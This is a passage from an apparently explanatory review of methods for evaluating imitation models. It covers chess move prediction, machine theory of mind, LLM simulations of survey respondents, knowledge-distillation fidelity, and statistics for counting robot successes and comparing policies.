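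Maia picks its move without looking ahead. Adding even a short search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, which helps explain why chess engines predict people's moves poorly. An engine searches for the move that works best against good replies, whereas a person with a few minutes for the whole game often plays a move that looks natural.

Most of what the nine versions learned was common to all levels. Even the versions for 1100-rated and 1900-rated players chose the same move in 65% of positions.

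*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) has since improved on those scores. It replaces the separate versions of Maia with one model that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Averaged over three skill groups, the model matched 53.25% of moves, compared with 51.39% for the best single version of Maia used for every group. Choosing the best of the three tested versions for each group would have raised Maia's average to 52.4%, reducing the gain to about 0.8 points.

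Maia-2 improved more clearly in how its predictions change with skill. As a player's rating rises, the probability of finding the correct move should usually rise too. The predicted probability rose steadily in only 1% of positions with the separate Maia versions, and in 27% with Maia-2. Part of the disagreement between models trained separately for neighbouring skill levels is training noise, which an evaluator could mistake for a real difference between the players.

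*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, a model that uses the whole game so far to predict the player's next move, how long the player will take over it, and whether the player will resign. Allie predicted 55.7% of moves correctly, compared with 53.7% for the general-purpose language model GPT-3.5 and 51.6% for whichever Maia version was closest to the players' ratings. Allie was tested on blitz games and Maia-2 on slower ones, so their results do not show which predicts better.

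A player's behaviour also includes how long they think and when they resign. Allie's predicted thinking times correlated at 0.70 with the real ones. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human had resigned, and in 0.1% of those where the human had played on. Because a game has dozens of positions, even that low rate could lead Allie to resign too early in a noticeable share of games.

Zhang and colleagues also let Allie play 2,412 people online, with its strength set to match each opponent's. Without search, it played at about a 2136 level against opponents rated around 2500. With a search that ran longer in positions where Allie predicted a human would think longer, its level against those opponents rose to 2528. Across all rating groups, the average gap between Allie's strength and its opponents' fell from 127 points to 49, while move matching rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%. A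 few bad moves can lose a game, but they have almost no effect on an average over 884,049 positions. An evaluator who wants an opponent of the right strength therefore has to measure strength directly.

Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, wrote descriptions of textbook strategies, such as controlling the centre, and gave simple machine-learning models the state of each strategy instead of the board. They report a 25% improvement, with Maia as their baseline. But their models cover only openings, most of which Maia's own tests leave out. The models also learn to classify whether a player made a given move, from data with equal numbers of played and unplayed moves. This is easier than predicting which of all the legal moves the player chose, so the improvement may not carry over to Maia's test.

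A model can match a skill level without matching a particular person. Tang and colleagues mention later work that trained Maia further on one player's games, and a model that identifies players from their moves. An evaluator could also test whether such a model attributes an imitator's games to the player it is meant to imitate.

### Machine theory of mind

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of new agents. Its trained weights encode what agents have in common. For each new agent, it also computes a short numerical summary of past behaviour, which is the part of the model specific to that agent.

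The agents in their main experiment were programs moving through small mazes, each looking for a favourite object. Some could not see the maze, some saw only nearby squares and had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet learned from 120 agents and then predicted 120 new ones in new mazes. Rabinowitz and colleagues measured the log loss of its predictions for the agent's next action:

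| Information given to ToMnet | Log loss on new agents (nats) |
|---|---|
| Current state of the maze | 1.12 |
| Current state and the agent's past runs | 0.86 |
| Current state and another agent's past runs | 1.62 |
| Current state and the present run so far | 0.98 |
| Current state, past runs and the present run so far | 0.73 |

Giving ToMnet the agent's past runs lowered its loss by 0.26 nats, which means it assigned about 30% more probability, on average, to the agent's actual moves. The gain was almost as large when ToMnet already had the current run, so the past runs contained information that the current run did not.

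The row with another agent's runs is a control that tests whether the improvement comes from information about this agent or merely from having more input. Guessing uniformly among the five possible actions gives a loss of 1.61 nats, and ToMnet did no better than that when given the wrong agent's history.

Given all the information, ToMnet had a loss of 0.72 on the agents used in training and 0.73 on the new ones, so what it had learned generalised to agents outside the training set. The new agents came from the same three types, though, and a gain on new individuals may not extend to new types. In an earlier experiment with agents that moved at random, each according to its own fixed probabilities, ToMnet predicted less well when the new agents came from a different kind of population.

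Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested ToMnet on agents that were wrong about where objects were. In some runs, the objects switched places while the agent was away, and an agent that had not seen the switch kept heading for the old location. ToMnet mostly predicted this mistake, even though it was given the whole maze, and even when its training had included no such switches. However, it also predicted that agents would react slightly to changes they could not see.

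Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, moved the problem to simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 possible destinations. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. The model sees part of the current route, along with earlier routes by the same pedestrian, and has to name the destination. The table gives its accuracy for new pedestrians with combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training:

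| Model | Halfway along the route | Full route |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks places by the pedestrian's past visits | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| Network, current route only | 27.5% | 43.8% |
| Network, current and earlier routes | 28.3% | 41.5% |
| Same, also trained to state desires and beliefs | 28.8% | 44.9% |
| Same, and must predict through those desires and beliefs | 38.0% | 55.9% |
| Hand-built planner that assumes near-shortest routes | 39.8% | 94.2% |

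Giving the network the pedestrian's earlier routes raised its score by less than one point halfway along and lowered it by two points at the end. The last network, which Doering and colleagues call BDIBottleneck, has the same history but can use it only through its estimates of what the pedestrian wants and believes. It gained about ten points. So when a personal model shows no gain, the records may still contain useful information that the model uses poorly.

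Most of the benefit seems to come from the desire estimates. On the ordinary test sets, a version without them was much worse than the full model, while a version without the belief estimates was within one point of it. Both BDIBottleneck and the network above it in the table also trained on the pedestrians' true desires and beliefs, which the simulator supplied but which nobody has for real people.

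The belief estimates show that accuracy can mislead without a baseline. BDIBottleneck was right about 76.1% of the beliefs. But a pedestrian wrongly believes at most five of the 24 places to be closed, so a program that always answers "open" is right at least 79% of the time. The F1 score for false beliefs combines the share of false beliefs that a model finds with the share of its "closed" answers that are correct. BDIBottleneck scored 33.3% on this measure, while the "open" program would score zero. The model had therefore learned something about false beliefs, even though it was less accurate than a constant answer.

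### People simulated by language models

Researchers also use language models to predict how particular people will answer survey questions. Many normalise the result by the person's own consistency, which has the weakness described above. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) reviews two well-known cases. In the first, researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations predicted people's answers about 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In the second, Twin-2K-500, the simulations had an accuracy of 0.717, or 87.7% of the human ceiling.

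Neither percentage shows how much the models had learned about individuals, because neither subtracts what a population model would have scored. The scoring rule in the Twin-2K-500 project also gives credit for near misses. For a predicted answer ŷ and a real answer y on a scale whose ends are R apart, it is

$$\text{ordinal alignment}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\hat y_i-y_i|}{R}$$

A program that always chooses the middle of a five-point scale scores 0.70 if people use every answer equally often, and higher if they favour the middle.

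A follow-up study tested simulations of the same people on material unlike the questions used to build them. The simulated answers had an average correlation of only about 0.20 with the real ones, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people, and they drifted towards the population average. The high normalised scores therefore did not extend to new situations.

Predicting each person's answer well is also different from reproducing the range of answers in a group. Suppose 80 out of 100 people would answer "yes" to a question. A model that predicts "yes" for everyone is right 80% of the time, but it produces a simulated group in which no one disagrees. A model that assigns 80 "yes" answers at random reproduces the 80/20 split exactly but is right only 68% of the time on average.

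In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models more and more information about each person they were simulating. After each addition, they measured the models' accuracy on individuals and the total variation distance between the simulated and real populations. The data came from surveys on party preference, immigration and religion, and from social-media reactions to the collapse of a company's share price. Both measures generally improved, but in 26% of the steps one improved while the other got worse.

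In one case, Qwen3-235B predicted whether people thought immigration was good or bad for their country. Giving it 25% of each person's profile instead of 12.5% raised its accuracy by about 9% in relative terms. But its share of "quite good" answers rose from 35% to 44%, further from the true share of 31%, and the distance between its answers and the real population's grew from 0.20 to 0.22. The opposite happened in a case on the social-media task, where the distance fell by about a fifth and individual accuracy fell by about 5%.

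Simulating more people does not fix a poor population fit. Wang and colleagues found that the population distance levelled off after 50 to 100 simulated people, whereas for samples of real people it kept falling towards zero. The remaining error came from bias in the models, which a larger sample only measures more precisely. A company that wants to forecast a vote should judge its model by the population distance, while one that wants to anticipate a particular customer should use individual accuracy or log loss.

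### Agreement with a teacher, and ability

Sometimes the demonstrator is a neural network. In *knowledge distillation*, engineers train a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", usually to get a model that is smaller or needs less compute. Distillation is convenient for studying *fidelity*, how closely a model's behaviour matches that of the agent it learned from, because the evaluator can read the teacher's probabilities directly for any input.

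In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity by the share of inputs on which the student and teacher have the same top answer. They also measured it by the average KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's, which reflects their less likely answers too. They measured ability separately, as accuracy on the true labels.

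On an easy task, recognising handwritten digits with a small network, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images when given enough examples. The teacher was only about 85% accurate, so the student had copied its mistakes too. On a harder task with 100 kinds of object, agreement stayed far lower, even though the student had the same design as the teacher and could in principle have matched it perfectly. With a small training set, the student was more accurate than its teacher, but as the training set grew, it agreed with the teacher more and became less accurate.

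A student that agreed with its teacher everywhere would have exactly the teacher's accuracy, so a student that does better must disagree with it somewhere. When the teacher was a much stronger group of networks, students that agreed with it more tended to be more accurate, though not always.

Ability can also make fidelity look higher than it is. Stanton and colleagues give an example of three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 75% and 95% models must both be right on at least 70% of inputs, so they agree on at least that many. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60%. The 75% model therefore looks like the better copy, even though neither model learned from the 95% model.

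One way to test whether a student has learned its particular teacher is to train a second student in the same way from a different, independent teacher. If both students agree with the first teacher equally often, the agreement comes from general ability. Only the first student's extra agreement counts as learning that teacher in particular. The second student serves the same purpose as a population model, and the same control would work for robots or game players.

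*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports a similar separation in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation improved the smaller models' average performance across reasoning and instruction tasks by up to 10%. In mathematics, however, students' performance had no statistically significant correlation with how often they gave the teacher's answer. Students that performed well also did not always reproduce the teacher's reasoning. The evidence on reasoning is weaker because it relies on BLEU, which measures overlap in words and phrases and can give a low score to the same calculation written in different words.

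Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained students on a tenth of the teacher's images, again with 100 kinds of object. Students that learned from the correct labels reached 35% accuracy, and those that learned from the teacher's probabilities reached 61%. Learning from this teacher made the students much more accurate, but their fidelity to it has to be measured separately.

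Fidelity matters most when people use the student as evidence about the teacher. Stanton and colleagues give the example of copying a large, opaque model into a simpler one to understand the original. If the simple model is accurate for different reasons, studying it will give a wrong picture of the original.

### Comparing whole runs

For agents that take many steps, an evaluator can also compare sequences of actions. A simple measure is the edit distance described in the previous section, applied to actions instead of characters and divided by the length of the longer sequence. In the grid example from the beginning, imitator A falls into the pit and has a distance of 0.6 from the demonstrator. Imitator B reaches the goal by the other route, but its distance is 1.0, the largest possible.

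Such a distance is hard to interpret by itself, since an agent's own runs also differ from one another. Suppose two runs by the same agent are 0.20 apart on average, and runs by different agents are 0.45 apart. An imitator whose runs are 0.25 from the agent's is then almost as close to the agent's runs as those runs are to each other. If different agents were also only 0.25 apart, the same result would not show that the imitator had learned anything specific to this agent.

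The *cultural transmission metric* applies the same idea to task scores. Researchers at DeepMind introduced it for agents that act alongside an expert in a simulated world and can learn by watching it. The evaluator runs the agent with the expert present throughout, with the expert leaving halfway, and alone. If the agent's scores are A<sub>full</sub>, A<sub>half</sub> and A<sub>solo</sub>, and the expert's own score is E, then

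$$\text{CT}=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

Subtracting the solo score removes whatever the agent could do without the expert. Here are four invented agents, with an expert that scores 10:

| Agent | Expert present | Expert leaves halfway | Alone | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, ignores the expert | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
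| Follows the expert, remembers nothing | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows imperfectly, remembers some | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Follows and remembers perfectly | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The skilled agent would score near the top on a test that measured only success, yet it learned nothing from this expert. The metric can still mislead, because the agent that remembers nothing gets a higher score than the one that remembers some of what it saw. Separate scores for the periods before and after the expert leaves show the difference. If points accumulate evenly, the agent with some memory earns about 4 points before the expert leaves and 3 afterwards, compared with 1 in half a run without the expert. The agent with no memory earns nothing after the expert leaves.

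The metric also does not measure how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the expert's. An agent that watches the expert to locate the goal and then takes its own route there can score as high as one that copies every step.

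## Running the imitator and counting successes

An imitator's measured success rate depends on what counts as success, where the runs start, who judges them and how many runs there are. Most guidance on these choices comes from robotics, where a person usually has to judge each run.

### Before the first run

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, hesitated, put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Of the three of them who watched, two called the run a failure and one called it a success. A criterion such as "the robot poured the ice into the sink" can't resolve the disagreement because it doesn't cover what happens to the cup. They recommend that the person who designed the task write a detailed criterion before testing and that someone else apply it, which makes gaps in the wording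 easier to notice.

Numerical thresholds for success also need care. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, cites a system whose success rate can change by nearly 20 percentage points when its developers score the same runs with different thresholds. An evaluator who picks the thresholds after seeing the runs can pick those that favour their own model.

The starting conditions can affect the success rate more than the choice of policy does. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements of the shirt, and the policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had been given more of the easy arrangements, it would have looked much better than the other. To start both policies from the same arrangements, an evaluator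 can overlay a saved photograph of each one on the live camera image and move the objects until the two match.

Matched starting conditions also reveal the effect of changes in the surroundings. One of the shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of the arrangements, but failed all eight runs from the same four after someone reorganised the laboratory.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues also advise alternating between the policies within one session, without telling the judge which one is running. Alternating distributes the effects of changing lighting and robot wear across the policies, and blinding keeps the judge from scoring unclear trials in favour of a preferred policy.

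*Mulligan* (2026), on collecting training data with robots, follows most of this advice. Its real-world tests start every policy from the same 50 states, none of which appeared in the training data. In its simulated tests, the researchers decide in advance which saved version of each model to score. Reporting the best of many tested versions would favour one that scored well by luck.

### How many runs

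Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate. A 95% confidence interval shows how rough: if evaluators repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. For a measured success rate p̂ in n independent runs, the *Wilson interval* is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

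The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), has zero width after ten successes in ten runs, which wrongly implies that the policy can never fail. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. The first three rows below match the intervals for ten runs in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically.

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
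| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

Eight successes in ten runs could therefore come from a policy that fails half the time. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, uses ten runs per task but recommends at least 100 for conclusions about any single task. Researchers rarely do that many on real robots. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that ten was the most common number of real runs per condition among the papers on robot hands that reported one. Nineteen of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments did not report how many runs they had done.

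Comparing two policies takes more runs than people tend to expect. Suppose one policy has a true success rate of 80% and the other 60%. With ten runs each, the worse policy has about a 22% chance of doing at least as well as the better one. The number of runs per policy needed to detect a difference between true rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> is approximately

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},\qquad \bar p=\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}$$

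The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference between equally good policies, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. To distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 60%, n is about 82 runs per policy. For 70% against 60%, it is about 356, the figure that *Physical AI* gives, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study from the Toyota Research Institute, warns against comparing two policies by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. If one policy succeeds in 80 of 100 trials and another in 66, their intervals overlap between 71% and 75%, yet a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.03.

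Starting both policies from the same states can reduce the number of runs needed. McNemar's test, used earlier on chess moves, counts only the states from which one policy succeeds and the other fails. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference, assuming the policies' outcomes differ on 30% of the states. If their successes were unrelated, policies with success rates of 80% and 60% would have different outcomes on 44% of the states, and the evaluator would need about 84 pairs. Matching therefore saves runs only if the same states tend to be hard for both policies.

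All these calculations assume that runs are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark, has robots do one job after another without resetting the scene, so a part dropped in the first job can spoil the next three. Counting the four jobs separately would make the result look more certain than it is, so the evaluator should treat the sequence as one observation.

Comparing two training methods requires several trained policies from each, because training the same model again with a different random seed can produce a better or worse policy. Running the same two policies more times does not account for this variation.

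Simulation can replace some of the real runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated runs with a few real ones. The evaluator runs some starting conditions in both settings and uses the differences to correct the simulated average. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, this saves up to a quarter of the real runs if simulated and real outcomes are closely related, and none if they are unrelated. Without such a correction, simulated runs can be badly misleading. The survey mentions a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated runs and 47 of 50 real ones on the same task.

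### Stopping early

An evaluator who finds no clear difference after 20 runs will want to do 20 more and test again. With an ordinary test, repeated testing raises the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist. If two policies are equally good and the evaluator tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of runs, the chance that at least one test finds a difference is about 14%.

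A *sequential test* lets the evaluator check the results repeatedly as runs accumulate. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, introduced one called STEP for runs that either succeed or fail. The evaluator sets a maximum number of runs, and STEP calculates in advance which results at each point are strong enough to stop testing. On a towel-folding task, two policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 runs each, and STEP would have needed about 20 runs of each to tell them apart. On a task of putting a carrot on a plate, two other policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of runs, and STEP had not reached a decision after 100 runs of each.

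Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to partial credit. Their test, N-SCORE, keeps a running measure of evidence X, which starts at 1. After each pair of runs, the evaluator updates it:

$$X_{\text{new}}=X_{\text{old}}\,\bigl(1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0)\bigr)$$

Here r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>0</sub> are the scores of the new and old policies, from 0 to 1, and ξ is a number from 0 to 1 chosen before the pair is run. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check X after every pair and stop once it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the new policy is better. For example, if ξ is fixed at 0.5, X is multiplied by 1.5 when only the new policy succeeds and halved when only the old one does, so the evaluator could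 stop after eight pairs if the new policy won them all.

The Toyota study used 500 runs on five real-robot tasks. Applied to the same tasks, STEP would have needed 376 runs, and N-SCORE with partial credit would have needed 286. On two of the tasks, scoring with partial credit settled the comparison after 29 and 36 runs per policy, while scoring only success or failure had not settled it after 50.

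However, partial credit measures progress rather than success. A policy that always stops 90% of the way through the task has higher average progress than one that finishes in 80% of trials and does nothing in the rest. If only finished tasks are useful, the second policy is better, and a test based on progress, though faster, would favour the wrong one with high confidence.

Comparing several policies increases the chance of error, because each pair needs its own comparison and six policies make 15 pairs. The standard correction divides the 5% risk of error equally among the pairs, so each comparison needs more runs. In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) reassign the risk from pairs already settled to those still open, and concentrate the remaining runs there. They report needing up to 50% fewer real runs than earlier methods with the same protection against error.

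### What a success rate hides

Two policies with similar success rates may need different repairs. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two policies that had to put an energy bar on a tray. One succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and the other in 14. In six of its seven failures, the first policy could not grasp the bar or dropped it. The second picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it either moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. An evaluator can find such differences with almost no extra work by recording the type of each failure. Some types, such as a robot never starting to move, are easy to overlook unless the evaluator lists them in advance.

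**Partial progress.** For a task with several stages, the evaluator can record which ones the robot completes. Kress-Gazit and colleagues did this for three policies that had to flip a pancake and serve it on a plate:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked up both spatulas | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Flipped the pancake | 18 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Picked up the pancake | 15 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 5 of 23 |
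| Completed the task | 15 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 23 |
| Collided with something | 0 of 18 | 2 of 17 | 0 of 23 |

Policy C flipped the pancake every time, which its 17% success rate doesn't show. Almost all its failures came from lifting the pancake afterwards, so that is the step to improve.

*Sub-goal completion* turns such a record into one number, the average share of stages completed. The score depends on how the evaluator divides up the task, since splitting an easy stage in two raises the score of a policy that always completes it. The score also depends on whether a stage still counts if the robot later undoes it. Zhou and colleagues use the best value reached during the run, so a robot that lifts a kettle and then drops it can still get credit for lifting it.

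Under the criterion for the energy bar, a run counted as a success even if the robot knocked into other objects. The evaluator should therefore also report the number of violations, such as collisions, spills or excessive force, for both successful and failed runs. The report should note how serious each violation was, because one broken glass may matter more than ten light touches.

A program can do some of the counting. Kress-Gazit and colleagues wrote a rule requiring a robot's hand to stay above a certain height whenever it was touching something, and calculated from sensor readings how far each run was from breaking the rule. In simulation, violations can raise the success rate. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes simulated hands that sink into the object they are holding, so the object gets stuck and cannot fall.

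**Inefficient routes.** In a test of six policies for pushing a bowl, two successful runs of the same policy took 4 and 15 seconds. In the slow one, the robot moved back and forth above the bowl before touching it. Researchers who work on navigation often use *success weighted by path length*:

$$\text{SPL}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}G(\tau_j)\,\frac{\ell_j}{\max(p_j,\ell_j)}$$

As before, G(τ<sub>j</sub>) is 1 if run j succeeds and 0 if it fails. The path taken has length p<sub>j</sub>, and the shortest possible path has length ℓ<sub>j</sub>. On the grid from the first example, where the shortest route has ten steps, an imitator that always arrives after 20 steps scores 0.5, as does one that takes the shortest route half the time and falls into the pit otherwise. The plain success rate, reported alongside this score, is 1 for the first imitator and 0.5 for the second.

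The weighted score can also penalise good imitation. If the demonstrator carries a hot pan the long way round to avoid a child, an imitator that does the same scores lower than one that takes the direct route. In such cases, the demonstrator's path length is a better reference than the shortest path.

An imitator can succeed by luck, as when a robot drops a ball that happens to roll into the right cup. Repeating the run from the same starting state shows whether the success was an accident. A stricter success criterion can also help. One benchmark in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* requires the final condition to hold continuously for a set time, so a momentary contact does not count.

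An imitator can succeed by a method the demonstrator would not have used. A robot asked to clear a table, for example, could push everything onto the floor. If the criterion is an empty table, the run counts as a success, and the other measures may miss the problem unless someone listed it as a violation. People who watch the demonstration and the robot's run side by side can notice methods that no one anticipated. *RoboArena*, a project described in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), has used blind comparisons of this general kind at seven institutions, with more than 600 real runs. Its judges compare robots with each other, but to judge imitation they would also need to see the demonstrator.

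### The Imitator Game

Zhou and colleagues built such a comparison into The Imitator Game, the benchmark with the tea-making example from the first section. It has four levels. At the first, the scene matches the demonstrator's. At the second, objects have been moved. At the third, an object is replaced with another of the same kind, and at the fourth, with one of a different kind.

The evaluation covered nine models, some in several versions, for 15 variants in all. Some models receive the video itself, and others a written description of it. Each variant attempted ten tasks, five from the training data and five new, at all four levels in simulation. Four of the models also did so on real robots.

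In simulation, a program checked whether each run reached the goal. Ten volunteers also compared runs, both in simulation and on real robots. They watched the demonstration next to two robots' attempts in the same scene, without knowing which models or level they were watching. They judged whether each attempt succeeded, partly succeeded or failed, rated the quality of the imitation from 0 to 10, and chose the better attempt. The volunteers made 20,000 comparisons. In simulation, the success rates from their judgements correlated at 0.86 with the program's. On real robots, only the volunteers judged success.

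A model can win most of its comparisons and still fail often, because a preference shows only which of two attempts is better, and both may be poor. On the trained tasks with real robots, a model called XSkill won 89% of its comparisons but succeeded in only 63% of its runs.

On new tasks, the models did badly when given only the video or its description. The best success rate was 13% in simulation, though XSkill reached 29% on real robots. The figure of below 13% for every model in the paper's summary covers only the simulation. Ten robot demonstrations of each new task helped most models greatly. The best, π<sub>0.5</sub>, rose from 9% to 85% in simulation. Without earlier training on the benchmark's data, it still reached 80% from the same demonstrations, so that training added only about five points.

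The evidence for the collapse at the fourth level, mentioned in the first section, comes from the four models on real robots. These are the success rates on the new tasks after the additional demonstrations:

| What differs from the demonstration | Real robots, average of four models | Real robots, XSkill | Simulation, all 15 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing important | 42% | 53% | 58% |
| Positions of the objects | 42% | 57% | 55% |
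| An object, replaced by one of the same kind | 39% | 56% | 37% |
| An object, replaced by one of another kind | 29% | 29% | 54% |

XSkill accounts for about two thirds of the average fall between the last two levels on real robots. It was run 75 times per level, with Wilson intervals of 45% to 67% at the third level and 20% to 40% at the fourth, so chance in individual runs is unlikely to explain its drop. But those runs cover only five tasks, each with one replacement object per level, and other replacements could have given a different result. On the trained tasks, the four-model average fell similarly, from 54% to 39%.

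In simulation, the third level was the hardest. Zhou and colleagues say this is because the simulated third level also changed which arm the robot had to use, and because robots could often handle the replacement objects at the fourth level much as they had handled the originals.

It is also unclear how much of the drop in success on real robots comes from misidentifying the demonstrator's purpose. An object of a different kind has a different weight and shape, so a robot may identify the right goal and still fail to grip the object. In one task, robots at the fourth level grasped a remote control but put it in the wrong place, did not lift it high enough, or let go too early. Only the first looks like a mistake about the goal. The training examples also covered all four levels, so a robot could succeed at the fourth without inferring the purpose from the video alone. When the models had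 to rely on the video or its description, their success rates on real robots were low at every level and did not fall at the fourth.

Another test shows that a robot can succeed without using the demonstration. Zhou and colleagues replaced the demonstration video with one of an unrelated task and left the robot's scene unchanged. One variant, ACT with the DINOv2 video encoder, still completed the original task in 30% of runs, down from 81% with the right video. It had trained on these tasks and could apparently recognise some of them from the objects in front of it. Another variant, which used the same encoder with a different method of choosing actions, fell from 67% to zero. The success rate with the wrong video provides a baseline for imitation, like the solo score in the cultural transmission metric.

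The four levels also show that "success" in imitation has no single meaning. Suppose a person drives in a nail with a hammer, and a robot with no hammer uses a stone. The robot achieves the same result by a different method. This is a failure if the person was demonstrating how to use a hammer, but a success if they wanted the nail in the wall. The video may not show which they intended, so the evaluator has to assume a goal when choosing the criterion for success. If that assumption is wrong, a robot can score 100% while pursuing the wrong goal.

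## How errors in single actions turn into failed tasks

If an imitator takes the demonstrator's action in 95% of recorded states and a task has 20 steps, the simplest estimate of its success rate is

$$0.95^{20}\approx 36\%$$

If a model matches the other agent's action 99% of the time, its estimated chance of completing a task is 82% over 20 steps and 37% over 100 steps. This estimate assumes that errors are independent and that a run succeeds only if every action matches. Real tasks often break both assumptions, so the true success rate can be much higher or much lower.

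### Why the simple estimate can be wrong

The estimate is too low when the imitator can succeed without matching every action. Some of its "errors" may be other valid actions, like tapping a search bar before typing. Others may be mistakes it can undo, such as opening the wrong menu and going back.

The product of the per-step accuracies is also too low when errors cluster in a few difficult tasks. Suppose an imitator is always right on half of the tasks and 90% accurate on the other half. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but it gets all 20 steps right in 56% of tasks, rather than the 36% that the product predicts. *OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a product of this kind to explain why agents that operate phones complete so few tasks. In its results, a fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B model matched 85.8% of the actions in recorded tasks of about five steps. The product predicts a perfect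 match on about 45% of tasks, but the model achieved 62%. The test used recorded screens, so the model could not recover from an error or take another route. The difference must therefore come from clustered errors and from tasks of different lengths.

Errors that are spread out have the opposite effect. An imitator that makes exactly one error in every 20-step task is 95% accurate but never gets a whole task right. Imitator A in the grid example was 90% accurate over ten steps. Multiplying those accuracies together predicts a 35% success rate, but it fell into the pit every time.

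The estimate can also be too high because errors lead to unfamiliar states, where further errors are more likely. This matters most in tasks that tolerate a few mistakes. If a 20-step task allows two errors and the imitator stays 95% accurate, it succeeds 92% of the time. If its accuracy drops to 50% after the first error, it succeeds only 44% of the time. The offline score is the same in both cases, because the demonstrator never visited the states where the accuracy drops.

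An imitator can reach unfamiliar states even when the evaluator counts no errors. A tap that counts as a match may still flip the wrong switch. A slightly wrong steering command moves the car slightly off the demonstrator's path, and the imitator chooses its next command from there.

### The quadratic bound

Researchers call this process *compounding error*. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed how much damage it can do in the worst case, without assuming that errors are independent. They measured the damage as a penalty between 0 and 1 at each step, such as 1 for every second that a car is off the road.

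Let H be the number of steps, known as the *horizon*, and let ε be the imitator's average error rate on the demonstrator's states. The argument is easiest to follow for a demonstrator that always does the same thing in the same state. Over a whole run by the demonstrator, the imitator would disagree Hε times on average, so the probability that it disagrees at least once is at most Hε. Until its first disagreement, the imitator is exactly where the demonstrator would have been, and the costs are the same. From then on, the worst possible outcome is a cost of 1 at every remaining step, or at most H in total. Therefore

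$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\; H\varepsilon\times H \;=\; H^2\varepsilon$$

Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. Suppose a driver has a 5% chance of making an error at each step, and the first error puts the car in a ditch it cannot leave. Over 20 steps, the car spends an average of 7.8 steps in the ditch. If each error put the car in the ditch for only one step, the average would be 1.

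A success rate has less to lose, because a run can fail only once. The same argument gives

$$\text{lost success}\;\le\; H\varepsilon$$

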